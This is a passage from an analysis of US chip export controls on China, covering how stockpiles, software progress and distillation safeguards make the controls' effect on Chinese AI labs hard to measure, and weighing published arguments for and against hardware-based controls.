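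Z.ai has also tried to get more from a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. This would be a gain from data and algorithms, at a time when Z.ai's larger model was late. But the claim is Z.ai's own, and total parameter counts are a poor measure of the computing saved.

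### Why the effects are hard to separate

Stockpiles delay the effect of chip rules. R1 came out 15 months after H800 sales ended. Companies that expect a ban buy more chips beforehand, so a restriction may at first increase their supply. Models released in the year after a rule mostly reflect chips bought before it.

Better methods hide part of the loss. Suppose a rule stopped a Chinese lab from getting any new chips while its American rival tripled its training compute every year. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year, the Chinese lab's effective compute would still grow tenfold a year, and it would keep releasing much better models. The rival's effective compute would grow thirtyfold. If the rival started with ten times as much, the lag in years after t years would be

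(log 10 + t × log 3) ÷ log 30

This gives a lag of about eight months at the start and twelve after a year, so even a complete freeze would add only four months in its first year. The uncertainty range from Kimi K3's score alone is about as wide, from three months to seven.

Restrictions also overlap. In the autumn of 2026, American companies strengthened their safeguards against distillation shortly before the government restricted overseas computing. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, either change could be the cause. The two may also reinforce each other, because a lab without distilled examples needs more chips for reinforcement learning.

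Finally, economists who study a policy usually look for a similar group that the policy didn't affect, but no other country has a set of labs comparable to China's with free access to chips. American labs aren't a suitable comparison because they also differ in money, data and talent, and they learn from Chinese methods.

Comparing Chinese labs with one another could help identify the chip rule's effect. After 17 February 2027, the rule should hurt labs that depend on rented foreign chips more than labs that own their chips or use Huawei's. If Moonshot fell behind DeepSeek while both faced the same safeguards against distillation, that would suggest the chip rule was the cause. The comparison would be imperfect because labs that lost overseas chips would compete for chips inside China, leaving fewer for other labs.

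### The case for and against chip-based controls

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware controls are futile because Chinese companies both obtain restricted chips and get more out of permitted ones. Its main example is Tencent, which used H20 chips for its Hunyuan-Large model. According to the paper, better software and model design had eroded the advantage that the United States expected from the controls.

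Defenders can accept most of this evidence and reject the conclusion. Tencent could use H20s because the 2023 limits left a useful chip on sale. This doesn't show that chips stopped mattering, since a lab needs more than six times as many H20s to match the arithmetic speed of H800s. Smuggling is evidence of weak enforcement. If SemiAnalysis is right about its scale, Chinese progress since 2022 is evidence of what labs can do under leaky controls, and much weaker evidence of what they could do under tight ones.

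*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to the aim of the controls, arguing that officials wrongly assume danger grows with the computing used to train large language models. An adversary could build a dangerous military system from specialised data, efficient algorithms and ordinary hardware, none of which the chip limits cover. The paper also argues that governments can easily renegotiate compute thresholds when their economic priorities change.

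The point about military systems may well be right, but it doesn't address whether chip controls slow frontier language models. BIS also justifies the November rule by citing risks from advanced models themselves, such as their use in cyberattacks and weapons development. The record better supports the point about renegotiation. Washington reversed its H20 restriction within about three months, apparently in part to get rare-earth materials, and then allowed sales of a much faster chip. Labs and chipmakers that expect such reversals have reason to wait for them.

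Another objection is that controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence. McGuire replies that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. For now, IFP's estimate of Chinese chip production supports the claim about Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology says that selling H200s doesn't seem to have weakened China's drive for self-sufficiency, and Beijing's slowness to approve them suggests the same. If China will build its own industry either way, selling it chips gives its labs more computing power in the short term without making China much more dependent on American chips.

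The controls also have drawbacks outside China. The November rule affects data centres in five countries that are not its main target, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes a trade-off between security and commercial competitiveness. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would harm American interests. They wrote this before the November rule, when they expected Congress to act first. The House had passed a remote-access bill in January by 369 votes to 22.
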